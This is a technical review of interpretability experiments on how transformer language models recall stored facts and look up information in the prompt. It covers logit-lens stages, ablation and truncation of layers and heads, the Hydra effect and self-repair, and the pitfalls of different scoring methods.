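Before removing anything, Merullo and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers. On the recall prompt about Poland, GPT-2 Medium's top token is at first uninformative, such as "A", "No" or "Unknown". They compare the later change from "Poland" to "Warsaw", at layer 19, to a function, get_capital(x). The model first brings up the argument, Poland ("argument formation"), and then replaces it with the function's output, Warsaw ("function application"). In the last stage, "saturation", "Warsaw" stays on top.

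When the prompt contains the answer, "Warsaw" reaches the top rank without "Poland" getting there first. Averages over many prompts show the same difference between recall and extraction. On recall prompts, the country rises in rank in most of the six models until the capital overtakes it about two-thirds of the way through the layers. This crossover does not appear on extraction prompts.

The argument can appear even when the model isn't about to name the capital. Without a worked example, GPT-2 Medium tends to write a full sentence, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", so its next token is "The". "Poland" is still the top token from layer 18 to layer 22, and "The" returns to the top only in the last layer.

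The term "saturation" is somewhat misleading because it refers only to the ranking. Later layers can still change a prediction's probability after its rank has settled. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small with 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". It found the same two stages, but the probabilities of both the country and the capital then fell steeply in the final layers. In the last layer, attention adds common tokens such as "and", and the feed-forward part pushes the vector towards an average token. Counteracting both effects raised the capital's probability from 5.5% to 25.9%.

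### One vector for many capitals

In the Poland example, the feed-forward part of layer 19 changes the lens's reading from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The lens still shows "Poland" after that layer's attention, before the model adds the feed-forward output.

Merullo and colleagues saved this output vector and tested whether it would work for other countries. They used prompts that repeat a meaningless pattern, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", where the natural next word is "China" and nothing suggests capitals. When they replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward parts with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all the countries, the capital typically moved from about tenth place to third, and it ranked first in 21.3% of cases. A similar vector for capitalising a word put the right word first in 53.5% of cases, and one for putting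 a verb in the past tense did so in 7.8%. The capital vector had no real effect on 37% of countries, and for Armenia it produced "Vienna".

A vector that is the same for every country can't contain the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but adding it can still put the right capital on top, as some invented scores show. Suppose that at layer 18, on a prompt about Poland, "Poland" scores 10, "Warsaw" 7 and "Beijing" 2. The saved vector lowers every country's score by 1 and raises every capital's by 4, so the scores become 9, 11 and 6. On a prompt about China, "China" starts at 10, "Beijing" at 7 and "Warsaw" at 2, and the same vector puts "Beijing" on top. The vector only favours capitals over countries. "Warsaw" beats "Beijing" on the first prompt because it was already 5 points ahead.

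That lead has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the unembedding, if the directions for "Poland" and "Warsaw" are similar, or from earlier layers. Lv and colleagues found one source in an attention head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The head brings the country's name to the last position, but it also does some of the recall. When they applied the head's matrices to a country's vector and decoded the result, the right capital appeared among the top five tokens. The feed-forward part of layer 10 then puts the capital ahead of the country. Decoded by itself, its output gives almost no probability to either one, but part of it points from the country towards the capital.

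*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes a similar division for prompts about which sport someone plays. Some attention heads extract attributes of the person, others extract many attributes that fit the relation (here, various sports), and some do both. The feed-forward parts also boost many attributes that fit the relation. These contributions add up, so an answer that fits both the person and the relation gets the highest score. On this account, late feed-forward parts help determine the kind of answer, and attention supplies much of the information about which answer of that kind fits the person.

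### Removing the feed-forward parts from the top

In their main experiment, Merullo and colleagues removed a sixth of the feed-forward parts at a time, starting at the top. Removing a feed-forward part sets m_l to zero in the layer's equations but leaves a_l in place, so attention in the late layers can still bring in information from the prompt.

Removing 24 of BLOOM's 70 feed-forward parts (39 billion parameters) reduced accuracy on the colour task by "17%" in the extraction version and "73% (down to 1% accuracy)" in the capitalised version. The second figure must be in percentage points. A relative drop of 73% that ended at 1% would have started below 4%, too low for the removal to make much difference. A drop of 73 points would have started at about 74%, which also fits the plotted results, whose scale runs to 80%. The 17% is presumably in points too. If it is relative, the loss in points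 was even smaller.

For the other models, the paper gives curves instead of numbers. In all of them, accuracy on the recall version fell well before accuracy on the extraction version, and the gap was clearest in the larger models. The introduction says that feed-forward parts can be "ablated entirely" with little loss on extraction, but the later discussion claims this for only some of them.

BLOOM could also have scored 1% while still finding the right colour, because "brown" counts as wrong on a prompt that calls for "Brown". A model that had lost only the ability to capitalise would score close to zero.

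### Putting one vector back

Another experiment by Merullo and colleagues shows how much of the loss is due to capitalisation. With the top third of its feed-forward parts removed, GPT-2 Medium scored 4.5% on the capitalised colour task. They then replaced each missing output with the same saved vector, taken from a prompt where the model had turned "brown" into "Brown". Accuracy rose to 29.5%, or 72% of the intact model's 41%. When they subtracted the vector instead, accuracy fell to zero. On the extraction version, both adding and subtracting the vector made results worse, and adding it did more damage, as expected when the right answer is in lower case.

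The vector contains no information about which object the question is about, so in the prompts where it restored the correct answer, the right colour must have reached the last position without the missing feed-forward parts. On this task, GPT-2 Medium mostly lost the ability to capitalise the colour.

Replacing an output with zero also removes any change that the layers make on every prompt. Every answer in this version starts with a capital, so the late layers can make much the same change each time, and zero ablation removes it. Replacing each output with its average over similar prompts would probably have preserved much of the accuracy. The collapse on the colour task is therefore weak evidence about where models store facts.

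The capitals task has no equally clear repair test. In the closest experiment, GPT-2 Medium had no worked example and gave the capital immediately only 5.6% of the time. Replacing the last five feed-forward outputs with the saved capital vector raised this to 33.0%. But the 5.6% comes from the intact model, which often could recall the capital but began a sentence instead. The result shows that one fixed vector can replace those five outputs for some countries. It doesn't measure how much recall the model loses without them.

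The vectors also worked less well in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The capitalising vector had a strong effect, but the past-tense vector had a weaker one and the capital-city vector had hardly any. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or that they needed to choose different layers.

The evidence is also limited to relations that are one-to-one or close to it, such as countries and their capitals or words and their capitalised forms. A fixed vector suits these relations because it shifts every input by the same amount. It suits a relation like "continent of" much less, since it would have to move Poland, Spain and Italy from different starting points to the same word.

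### What happens without late attention

Merullo and colleagues showed that recall depends more on late feed-forward parts than extraction does. They never removed late attention, so whether recall also depends on it remains open. A full comparison would require running each task once without the late feed-forward parts and once without late attention.

Bick and colleagues progressively removed attention from the layers of Llama 3.1 8B while keeping the feed-forward parts. Scores on knowledge benchmarks and MMLU fell in much the same way as when they removed entire layers, so the feed-forward parts alone did not preserve access to stored knowledge. This is unsurprising, because a feed-forward part can't retrieve a fact about a name unless attention has brought the name to its position. The remaining parts may also have failed because their input was unlike anything in training.

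*Look Before You Leap* (2026) compares the two parts more evenly by disabling attention, feed-forward parts or both in the same sliding span of layers. It measures how much more this affects factual tokens than function words. The gap was 9.9 for feed-forward parts and 7.1 for attention, and disabling both did not widen it further than disabling feed-forward parts alone. In this test, feed-forward parts therefore matter more for facts, but attention also matters substantially.

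The balance also depends on the model. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking early feed-forward parts greatly reduced recall in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, blocking early attention also greatly reduced it. A different test in the same paper, which disabled the layers identified by causal tracing, found only a small role for attention in the same Qwen and DeepSeek models. According to the paper, the first test is more reliable. Both tests concern where facts enter the computation in the early layers, so they don't contradict the results for late layers, but they are evidence against treating feed-forward parts as the only store of facts.

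### Tests on newer models

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions where the model's own answer conflicts with a passage in the prompt. They switched off eight feed-forward parts in the middle and later layers, chosen because they were more active when the model ignored the passage. Switching them off improved extraction without any retraining. On average over six datasets, the share of answers that matched the passage rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, and the share that came from memory fell from 10.9% to 6.3%.

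In a second set of tests, Huang and colleagues also trained the model to rely on the passage, and compared what happened when they disabled different parts:

| Disabled | Answers from the passage | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Eight feed-forward parts | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 68.4% | 6.8% |
| Entire layers | 62.5% | 6.0% |

Disabling attention lowered the model's use of the passage by only about one point, and disabling the feed-forward parts did not lower it, but disabling entire layers lowered it by seven points. If the two parts had completely separate jobs, the combined loss should have been close to the sum of the individual ones. Each part may be able to make up for the loss of the other, and the additional training may have helped. However, when Huang and colleagues disabled ten or more feed-forward parts, the model used the passage much less.

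A more selective edit also reduced recall more than extraction. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the feed-forward weights only in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B. They kept the directions in the weights that affect predictions across many kinds of text and removed those that matter for only a few examples. They wanted to stop the model from reciting its training data, and the edit cut recitation to between 3% and 16% of its original level. The model kept 93 to 99% of its accuracy on questions with a source text in the prompt, and 74 to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory.

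The loss varied widely across facts. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, whereas accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. The 2023 experiment tested capitals of countries, so its results may be a poor guide to how rarer facts respond to this kind of damage.

The stages that the lens showed in GPT-2 also appear in newer models, but only on some tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, decoded the layers of Llama 3 3B on two-step problems that it answered correctly. When the task was to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the lens showed the English opposite before the Spanish word. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. Other methods of reading and altering the vectors gave similar results, so the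 absence doesn't seem to be only a fault of the lens.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the model was more likely to skip the visible middle step when a single fixed vector could map the input word to the answer. So a simple shift like those found in GPT-2 may replace several steps of recall as well as one. This skipping also means that a model can recall a fact without its argument or any intermediate result reaching the top of the lens's ranking.

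## Cutting layers from the end: lookup in the prompt against stored knowledge

Merullo and colleagues left all the attention in place, but truncation also removes the late attention. If a model did its lookups in the last layers, truncation should hurt lookup at least as much as it hurts recall. Two studies of more recent models found that it hurt lookup less. Without its last 14 layers, Llama 3.1 8B kept almost all of its MMLU score, and without its last eight, Qwen3.5-9B could still look words up in a short dictionary. In both models, scores on benchmarks of knowledge and common sense fell steadily as layers were removed.

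### MMLU and the loss of one layer

Bick and colleagues removed the layers of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, starting with the last, and tested the model after each cut. They used MMLU, which the model answers by letter, and six benchmarks scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each option. The six are ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA (elementary science), PIQA (practical physical tasks), WinoGrande (deciding which of two people or things a sentence refers to) and HellaSwag. They call these benchmarks "knowledge-focused".

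The full model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. It scores 68.1% on MMLU and averages 68.5% on the other six benchmarks. As layers are removed, the six-benchmark average declines steadily, while the MMLU score stays nearly flat until removing one more layer, layer 17, makes it collapse.

To find out what that layer does, they took the model that ends at layer 17 and removed one layer at a time, putting each back before removing the next. Layers 16 and 17 both turned out to be critical for MMLU, and removing either one barely changed the knowledge average. They then switched off individual attention heads in these two layers, each of which has 32. One head in each layer was enough:

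| Layers kept | Heads kept in layer 16 | Heads kept in layer 17 | MMLU | Knowledge average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 31 | all | all | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| 0 to 17 | only head 22 | only head 24 | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| 0 to 17 | none | only head 24 | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| 0 to 17 | only head 22 | none | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| 0 to 17 | none | none | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so removing either head reduces the shortened model to chance. The knowledge average doesn't change, but it was already close to chance. Two of the six benchmarks offer two options and the others usually offer four, so guessing would average about 33%, only six points below the model's 39.1%.

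### Gather heads and aggregate heads

The two heads work in sequence. In the MMLU question about wireless networks, option B is "Access Point", followed by a line break. Head 22 in layer 16, which Bick and colleagues call a gather head, moves information from each option's tokens to the line break after that option, so that this one position holds a summary of the whole option, including its letter. Head 24 in layer 17, which they call an aggregate head, acts at the last position of the prompt, after "Answer:". It attends to the four line breaks, gives most weight to the one after "Access Point", and copies its contents to the last position. Because the aggregate head depends on what the gather head wrote, keeping only one of them is no better than keeping neither.

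Attention patterns can mislead, so Bick and colleagues also restricted what the two heads could attend to. The gather head could attend only to tokens within the same option, and the aggregate head only to the line breaks. MMLU accuracy stayed the same, so the heads don't need any other information from the prompt to do this job.

Another experiment restored the lookup mechanism to a model that had lost it. Bick and colleagues trained state-space layers to imitate Llama's layers one by one and assembled them into a new model. It scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then swapped Llama's original layers back in, one at a time. Most swaps barely changed the MMLU score or lowered it, but layer 17 raised it to 50%. Head 24 alone raised it to 44%, and adding head 27 from the same layer brought it to 50%. The lookup therefore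 depends on more than one head even within layer 17, and something else must explain the remaining 17-point gap to Llama.

### Looking up a number in a list

Bick and colleagues also tested lookup by itself, using a task that requires no stored knowledge. The prompt is a list of words paired with arbitrary numbers, such as "scallops:84", and the model has to give the number for one of the words. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes how the same two kinds of head would solve it. The gather head stores each word and its number at the line break after them, and the aggregate head finds the line break whose word matches the one in the question.

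This time they used the complete model. With 20 pairs in the list, it answered 85.6% correctly. Its accuracy was 76% without the gather head from layer 16 and 62% without the aggregate head from layer 17. The loss from removing the aggregate head grew as the list got longer.

These losses are much smaller than the truncated model's collapse to chance. MMLU also drops less in the complete model. Disabling ten lookup heads lowered the score only from 68.1% to 61.9%, and Bick and colleagues had to disable 20 to bring it down to 38.1%. Even with 20 heads disabled, the knowledge average was still 64.8%. So only the truncated model depends on one head in each of two layers. The complete model has other heads that can do the same lookup, some of them in layers that truncation removes.

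For the same reason, removing one layer at a time from a complete model can miss the lookup. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of list. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8, but removing any later layer left it nearly perfect. Several later layers may each be able to find the number, so the model could do without any one of them, and the first layers may matter only because everything else depends on them. The result therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that retrieval happens mainly in early layers.

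Removing a whole layer did less harm than removing one of its heads did in the earlier study, which remains odd. The difference could come from the length of the list or from the wording of the prompt, which strongly affects results on this test. Bick and colleagues saw clear effects of single heads with 20 to 30 pairs when the prompt ended without a space, as in "The value of the key 'scallops' is". With a space at the end, they needed much longer lists to see similar effects. They guess that the extra space spreads the work over more heads.

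### A jump at layer 19

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, repeated the truncation experiment on hybrid models, in which only some layers use ordinary softmax attention. The other layers use linear attention, which updates a fixed-size memory with each new token instead of keeping the earlier tokens available. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, and every fourth one uses softmax attention (layers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, counting from 0).

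Their prompts contain eight pairs such as "mango=wood", a question about one of them, and the beginning of a reply, so that the next token should be the value. As in the Llama study, they compared this with the average over the six knowledge benchmarks. Guessing gives different scores on different tests, so they rescaled every accuracy:

normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

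A normalised score of 0 means the shortened model does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the full model. In the dictionary task, guessing is right 1/8 of the time and the full model gets nearly every lookup right, so a score of 0.67 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.125 + 0.67 × 0.875, or 0.71.

Lookup stayed at chance at every cut below layer 19 and jumped to 0.67 when layer 19 was included. The knowledge benchmarks rose gradually with depth and were at 0.47 with 24 of the 32 layers, where lookup reached 0.94. By the same formula, the Llama model that ends at layer 17 scores 0.96 on MMLU and about 0.16 on the knowledge benchmarks, if guessing averages 33% on those. The contrast in Llama is therefore even larger than in its raw scores.

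The sharpness in Qwen may come partly from its design. Only softmax layers can attend directly to the dictionary, and only one layer in four is a softmax layer, so progress has to come in steps. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) gives some evidence for this from twelve other models, some hybrid and some with attention in every layer. Its questions require two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice, and Alice is in the garden, the model must first find Alice and then look her up to find the garden.

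They copied the last position's vector from one story into another where Alice is somewhere else. When the vector came from a low enough layer, the model looked Alice up in the new story and favoured the place given there. When it came from a higher layer, the vector already contained the place itself, so the model favoured the old story's answer. This change happened mainly at attention layers. It was spread over three to eight layers in models with attention in every layer, but over the equivalent of about two attention layers in hybrids that alternate attention with another kind of layer. A truncation curve for an ordinary transformer could therefore rise more gradually on this kind of task, even if the model looked things up in the same way.

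### Removing a block and transplanting its output

Truncating Qwen shows that lookup becomes possible at layer 19, but that layer may depend on computation in earlier layers. To study this, Zeng and colleagues tested each group of three linear-attention layers, which they call a block, in the complete model.

In the first test, they set the linear attention's output to zero throughout a block and kept all the feed-forward parts and softmax layers. When they did this to layers 16 to 18, just before layer 19, the model still answered every question correctly. Judged by accuracy alone, the block's linear attention would seem irrelevant.

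Two other measurements show that it isn't. Layer 19 put 0.83 of its attention on the right dictionary entry in the intact model, but only 0.06 without the block. Removing the block also cut the right value's lead over a competing value from 23.8 logits to 11.6. Layer 19 could no longer find the entry, but softmax layers 23 and 27 still could. They normally use the strong signal from layers 16 to 18, but later linear-attention layers supply a weaker signal about which word the question contains, which was enough for them to find the entry. When the dictionary gave the value first ("iron is the value of elder"), accuracy without the block did fall, to 0.76.

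If the explanation is right, the block should matter more when layers 23 and 27 are missing. Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues tests this. They cut the model after layer 19 and then removed all of layers 16 to 18, including the feed-forward parts. Accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.35.

In their second test, they took two prompts with the same dictionary, one with the query "banana" and the other with "ginger", and copied the block's output at the last position from the first run into the second. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model gave the value for "banana", although the query in its prompt was "ginger". Copying the output of any other block had no effect. Copying the outputs of single layers within the block had no effect either, so testing one layer at a time would have missed the block's role.

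The transplant works because the block determines the query that layer 19 compares with the dictionary entries. When Zeng and colleagues recomputed layer 19's attention with the query from a run without the block and the keys from a normal run, the layer picked the right entry only about half the time. With the query from the normal run and the keys from the run without the block, it picked the right entry every time. The block's memory already holds the word to look up before the last token, and copying only that memory from one run to the other also redirected the answer in 99% of pairs.

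Other Qwen3.5 models show how far the two tests can disagree. The scores are averages over several prompt formats. In the two largest models, no single block could redirect the answer, so Zeng and colleagues removed or transplanted several blocks together.

| Model | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
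| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Removing a block tests whether the model can manage without it, and the result depends on what else the model has. Transplanting the block's output tests whether that output controls the answer when everything else is working normally. Kale and colleagues point out another advantage of transplants. Removing a part puts the model in a state it is never otherwise in, whereas a transplanted vector is one the same model produced on a similar prompt.

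Removal can also make a component look more specialised than it is. Without the linear attention in Qwen's first block, accuracy on the dictionary task fell to 0.01. But when Zeng and colleagues replaced the whole block with a simple linear map that treats every token separately, accuracy returned to 1.00. For this task, later layers only needed the block to pass on each token's identity. The replacement did make the model worse at predicting text in general, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 10.6 to 44.7.

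### The Hydra effect

The recovery in Qwen has a well-known precedent in factual recall. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the importance of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts in two ways. The direct effect is what a part's own output adds to the answer's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they replace that output with one from another prompt and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

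In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it ought to be at least as large, since removing a part also deprives later layers of its output. For example, an attention part might add 3 to the answer's logit. After its removal, a later attention part might add 1.5 more than usual, and late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the leading word's logit, might lower it by 0.6 less. The logit would then fall by only 0.9, because the later layers made up for 70% of the loss.

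Those numbers are invented, but McGrath and colleagues found about 70% for the middle layers. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention in layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. When they ablated later layers, more of the recovery came from feed-forward parts, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it did. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the compensation was not learned from training with missing parts.

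They warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect. The warning applies directly to layers 16 to 18 of Qwen. In Chinchilla, however, a later layer contributed more than it normally does, whereas layers 23 and 27 of Qwen look up the entry even in the intact model. Much of Qwen's recovery could therefore come from duplicate lookups that those layers were already doing.

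Truncation partly avoids this problem because it removes all the layers above the cut, which could otherwise compensate. The head ablations in the shortened Llama therefore measure what two heads contribute without that compensation, not what they contribute in the complete model.

### Backup or release?

More recent work has asked whether later components really take over a lost function. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, break the recovery into parts, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", and certain heads fetch the name from earlier in the sentence. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the experimenters disable those heads, the fall in this score, H, is

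H = D − R − B − N

D is what the disabled heads used to contribute directly. R comes from heads that normally lower the answer's score but now lower it less. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward parts, and is the only term that could be a backup in the usual sense. N is a change in the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, the recovery after disabling the ten strongest heads was 0.97 logits, with 0.51 from B, 0.32 from R and the rest from N.

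The contribution of N comes from rescaling, without any component responding to the ablation. If an ablation makes the vector smaller, the final normalisation scales it back up, so whatever remains counts for more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect by ablating a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. That model runs its attention and feed-forward parts in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the head, and it still made up for part of the head's lost effect.

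Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general is a release and not a backup switching on. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They turned the signal in these neurons down in steps, past zero and on to its opposite, and measured how later components responded. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough. A component that always pushes against the signal should respond in proportion, along a straight line:

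E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal (1 in the intact model, 0 when removed and −1 when reversed), E is the component's contribution to the verdict, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A negative γ means the component counteracts the signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at two others fairly well.

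This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair already happens in the intact model. It doesn't rule out backups elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output clearly favours or disfavours words for "true" and "false". They also tested heads in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Of the ten heads that the intervention could affect, seven fitted the line, all with negative slopes.

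Whichever account is right, ablating one component at a time can miss components that compensate for others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a backup head above an ordinary head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the others by how much their contribution grew, raised this to 94%.

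Larger models don't always compensate better for removal. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 4B, 9B and 27B models withstood it much better than the two smallest did. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues found the reverse in the Pythia family, using ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of that loss, and the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about a quarter. The two results may be compatible, because the Pythia study measured logits and the Qwen study counted right answers. Qwen3.5-9B lost half of its lead in logits but got no answers wrong in the main format. A large model could repair less of the damage and still answer correctly because it started with a larger lead.

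### Scoring among a few candidates

The truncation results also depend on how the experimenters count a right answer. A truncated Qwen model rarely ranks the right value first in its whole vocabulary, so Zeng and colleagues compared only the eight values in the dictionary and took the one with the highest logit. If a truncated model gives "the" a logit of 9, "wood" a logit of 5 and the other seven values less than 5, its lookup of "wood" counts as correct, although the model would write "the".

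A score of 0.94 with 24 layers therefore means that the vector at the last position usually favours the right value over the other seven. This is a reasonable measure for finding where a lookup takes place, since it ignores common words that later layers would have suppressed. But it doesn't show that the shortened model can answer these questions. The removal and transplant tests on the complete model don't have this limitation, because the right value had to rank first in the whole vocabulary.

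MMLU scores have a similar limitation. Llama's score settled at 25% after the collapse, which is chance level when scoring compares only the four answer letters. If any token had been allowed as an answer, the score of a model that no longer produced those letters would have fallen towards zero.

The scoring method can even change which layers seem to matter. Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. Two of the methods compared the probabilities of given answers, and under both, only removing the earliest layers made much difference. The third had the model write out its answer, and removing middle and late layers then caused large drops too. To write an answer, the model has to rank the right token above every other token in its vocabulary, many times in a row.

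The knowledge benchmarks involve a choice among candidates too, but the candidates are whole phrases. The log-probability of an option is a sum over its tokens:

log P(option) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

A shortened model has to score every one of these tokens, and its scores have the same bias towards particular words as the logit lens. If the options contain different words, that bias affects them differently and can change which one scores highest, even when the model has the relevant fact. The dictionary task requires only one correct token, and the candidates are all short, common words for colours and materials.

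Neither study ran the matching test for recall, so some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.47 could come from the difference between choosing a word and judging a phrase. That test would use facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of Poland, and compare the right answer with seven other capitals at each cut.

### What the knowledge benchmarks reward

The six benchmarks are also a poor measure of stored facts. Song and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a test of common sense, and PIQA tests whether a model can pick the more workable of two ways to do something. WinoGrande is closer to extraction, since both candidate answers appear in the sentence. ARC and OpenBookQA test factual knowledge, but we can't tell from an average over all six whether facts, common sense or fluency declined first.

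The shortened Llama scores 66% on MMLU, so it must have information about which option is right. A model that could only connect letters with options would have no basis for choosing B over C in the wireless question, and would score 25%. Most of the knowledge that MMLU requires therefore seems to be usable by layer 17 in Llama, even though the same 18 layers can hardly make the right text more probable than the wrong text on the other benchmarks. Bick and colleagues instead conclude from the shortened Llama that a model can do well on MMLU with limited knowledge.

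That weakens the idea that the removed layers store the missing knowledge. They may partly serve to convert what the model has already computed into probabilities for ordinary text. However, the benchmarks contain different questions, so MMLU could depend on facts that are available in earlier layers.

To separate these explanations, researchers can keep the questions fixed and change only the form of the answer. Bick and colleagues did this with ARC-Challenge, although they disabled lookup heads in the complete Llama 3.1 8B instead of truncating it. With 20 heads disabled, accuracy fell from 54.9% to 47.3% when they scored the text of each option. When the model had to write its answer in a conversational version of the same questions, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 49.3%.

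## Controlling which layers can see a name that must be copied

Truncation removes whole layers, so it can't show whether the late layers of a complete model still need the prompt or only process what has already reached the last position. To find out, researchers keep all the layers and control which tokens each one can attend to. A 2024 experiment of this kind suggested that late layers need earlier tokens very little. In September 2026, another found that a model copying a name relies almost entirely on attention to that name in the second half of its layers.

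### Disturbing the earlier tokens

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the vectors of all the tokens before the current position, but not the vector at that position. "Freezing" gives every layer above layer k the earlier tokens' vectors from layer k. "Noise" replaces those vectors at layer k with random or shuffled numbers of the same overall size, and the later layers run as usual. They also skipped attention in every layer from layer k on.

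The experiments tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi-6B, which all have 32 layers, on 194 capitals, 1,000 SQuAD questions and 100 news articles to summarise. These models did badly at arithmetic, so the experiments on sums such as "1+2+3=" used Llemma 7B, a model tuned for mathematics.

| Task | Freezing matches the normal score | Noise matches the normal score |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | In about the top half of the layers | In about the top 30% |
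| Sums | In the top half | Only in the top 10% |
| SQuAD | From layer 20 (Llama 2), 25 (Yi) or 30 (Mistral) | From layers 25 to 27 in Llama 2, never fully in the others |
| News summaries | In the top layers of Llama 2 and Yi, not quite in Mistral | Only in Yi |

Skipping attention had much the same effect as noise, except on sums, where accuracy fell to chance wherever the skipping began.

In another test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked for the capital of Italy and replaced the vector at "Italy" with the one for "France" from a different prompt. The model answered "Paris" when they made the swap in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when they made it in the top third. They concluded that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then consolidate it at the current position. Csordás and colleagues later found a compatible pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. Around the middle of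 the model, each layer's output shrinks relative to the residual stream, most of all for attention, and it grows again only in the last few layers.

These results are weaker evidence about copying than about recall. A frozen vector contains its token, so late layers can still copy from it. The question about Italy requires recall, and the model no longer needs "Italy" once the last position has the information for "Rome". On SQuAD, which requires extraction, noise in the upper layers hurt two of the three models.

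An earlier paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), also found late copying in a small model. It traced how GPT-2 small predicts the last word of a sentence ending "John gave a drink to Mary". Three heads in layers 9 and 10, out of 12 layers numbered from 0, attend to the earlier "Mary" and copy it. Heads in earlier layers determine which name these three copy by adjusting their queries so that they attend less to "John".

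### A hundred names in five prompts

He and colleagues studied copying in Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They used 100 names, half of them one token long, such as "Einstein", and half two tokens long, such as "Emily Dickinson". They put each name into five short prompts that state the name and then ask for it. In three of these, the name comes at the end of a statement about a person, a visitors' register or a badge. The fourth says that the named person "is my friend". The fifth lists the name with "apple", "mouse" and "flute" and asks which item is a person's name.

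They sorted the answers into five categories:

- the exact name
- other words for the right person, such as the first name alone
- the wrong person, such as "newton" for "einstein"
- coherent text without a name, such as "i do not know"
- malformed text

The exact success rate counts only the first category. The general success rate also counts other words for the right person.

### Giving one window of layers access to the name

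In ordinary patching, a researcher inserts a name's vector at some layer, and every layer above can then attend to it. Inserting it lower down therefore gives the model more layers to work with, which makes the results for different depths hard to compare. He and colleagues avoid this with a method they call "genie-in-a-bottle", which gives access to the name only within a window of fixed size. For a window from layer 16 to layer 23, it takes three runs:

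1. The model reads the prompt with "Einstein" in it, as far as the start of the window. The researchers save the vector at the name's position.
2. The model reads the same prompt with a placeholder, such as "x", instead of the name. At the start of the window, the researchers put the saved vector in the placeholder's position. The last position can attend to it throughout the window, and at the end of the window they save the last position's vector.
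3. The model reads the placeholder prompt again. At the end of the window, the researchers insert the saved vector at the last position, and the remaining layers produce the answer.

In the third run, only the vector at the last position can contain the name. If the model answers "Einstein", that position must have picked up the name within the window. The other words in the prompt can't attend to the name's position in any run, so they can't pass the name on. In the main version of the test, the last position also can't attend to the placeholder outside the window.

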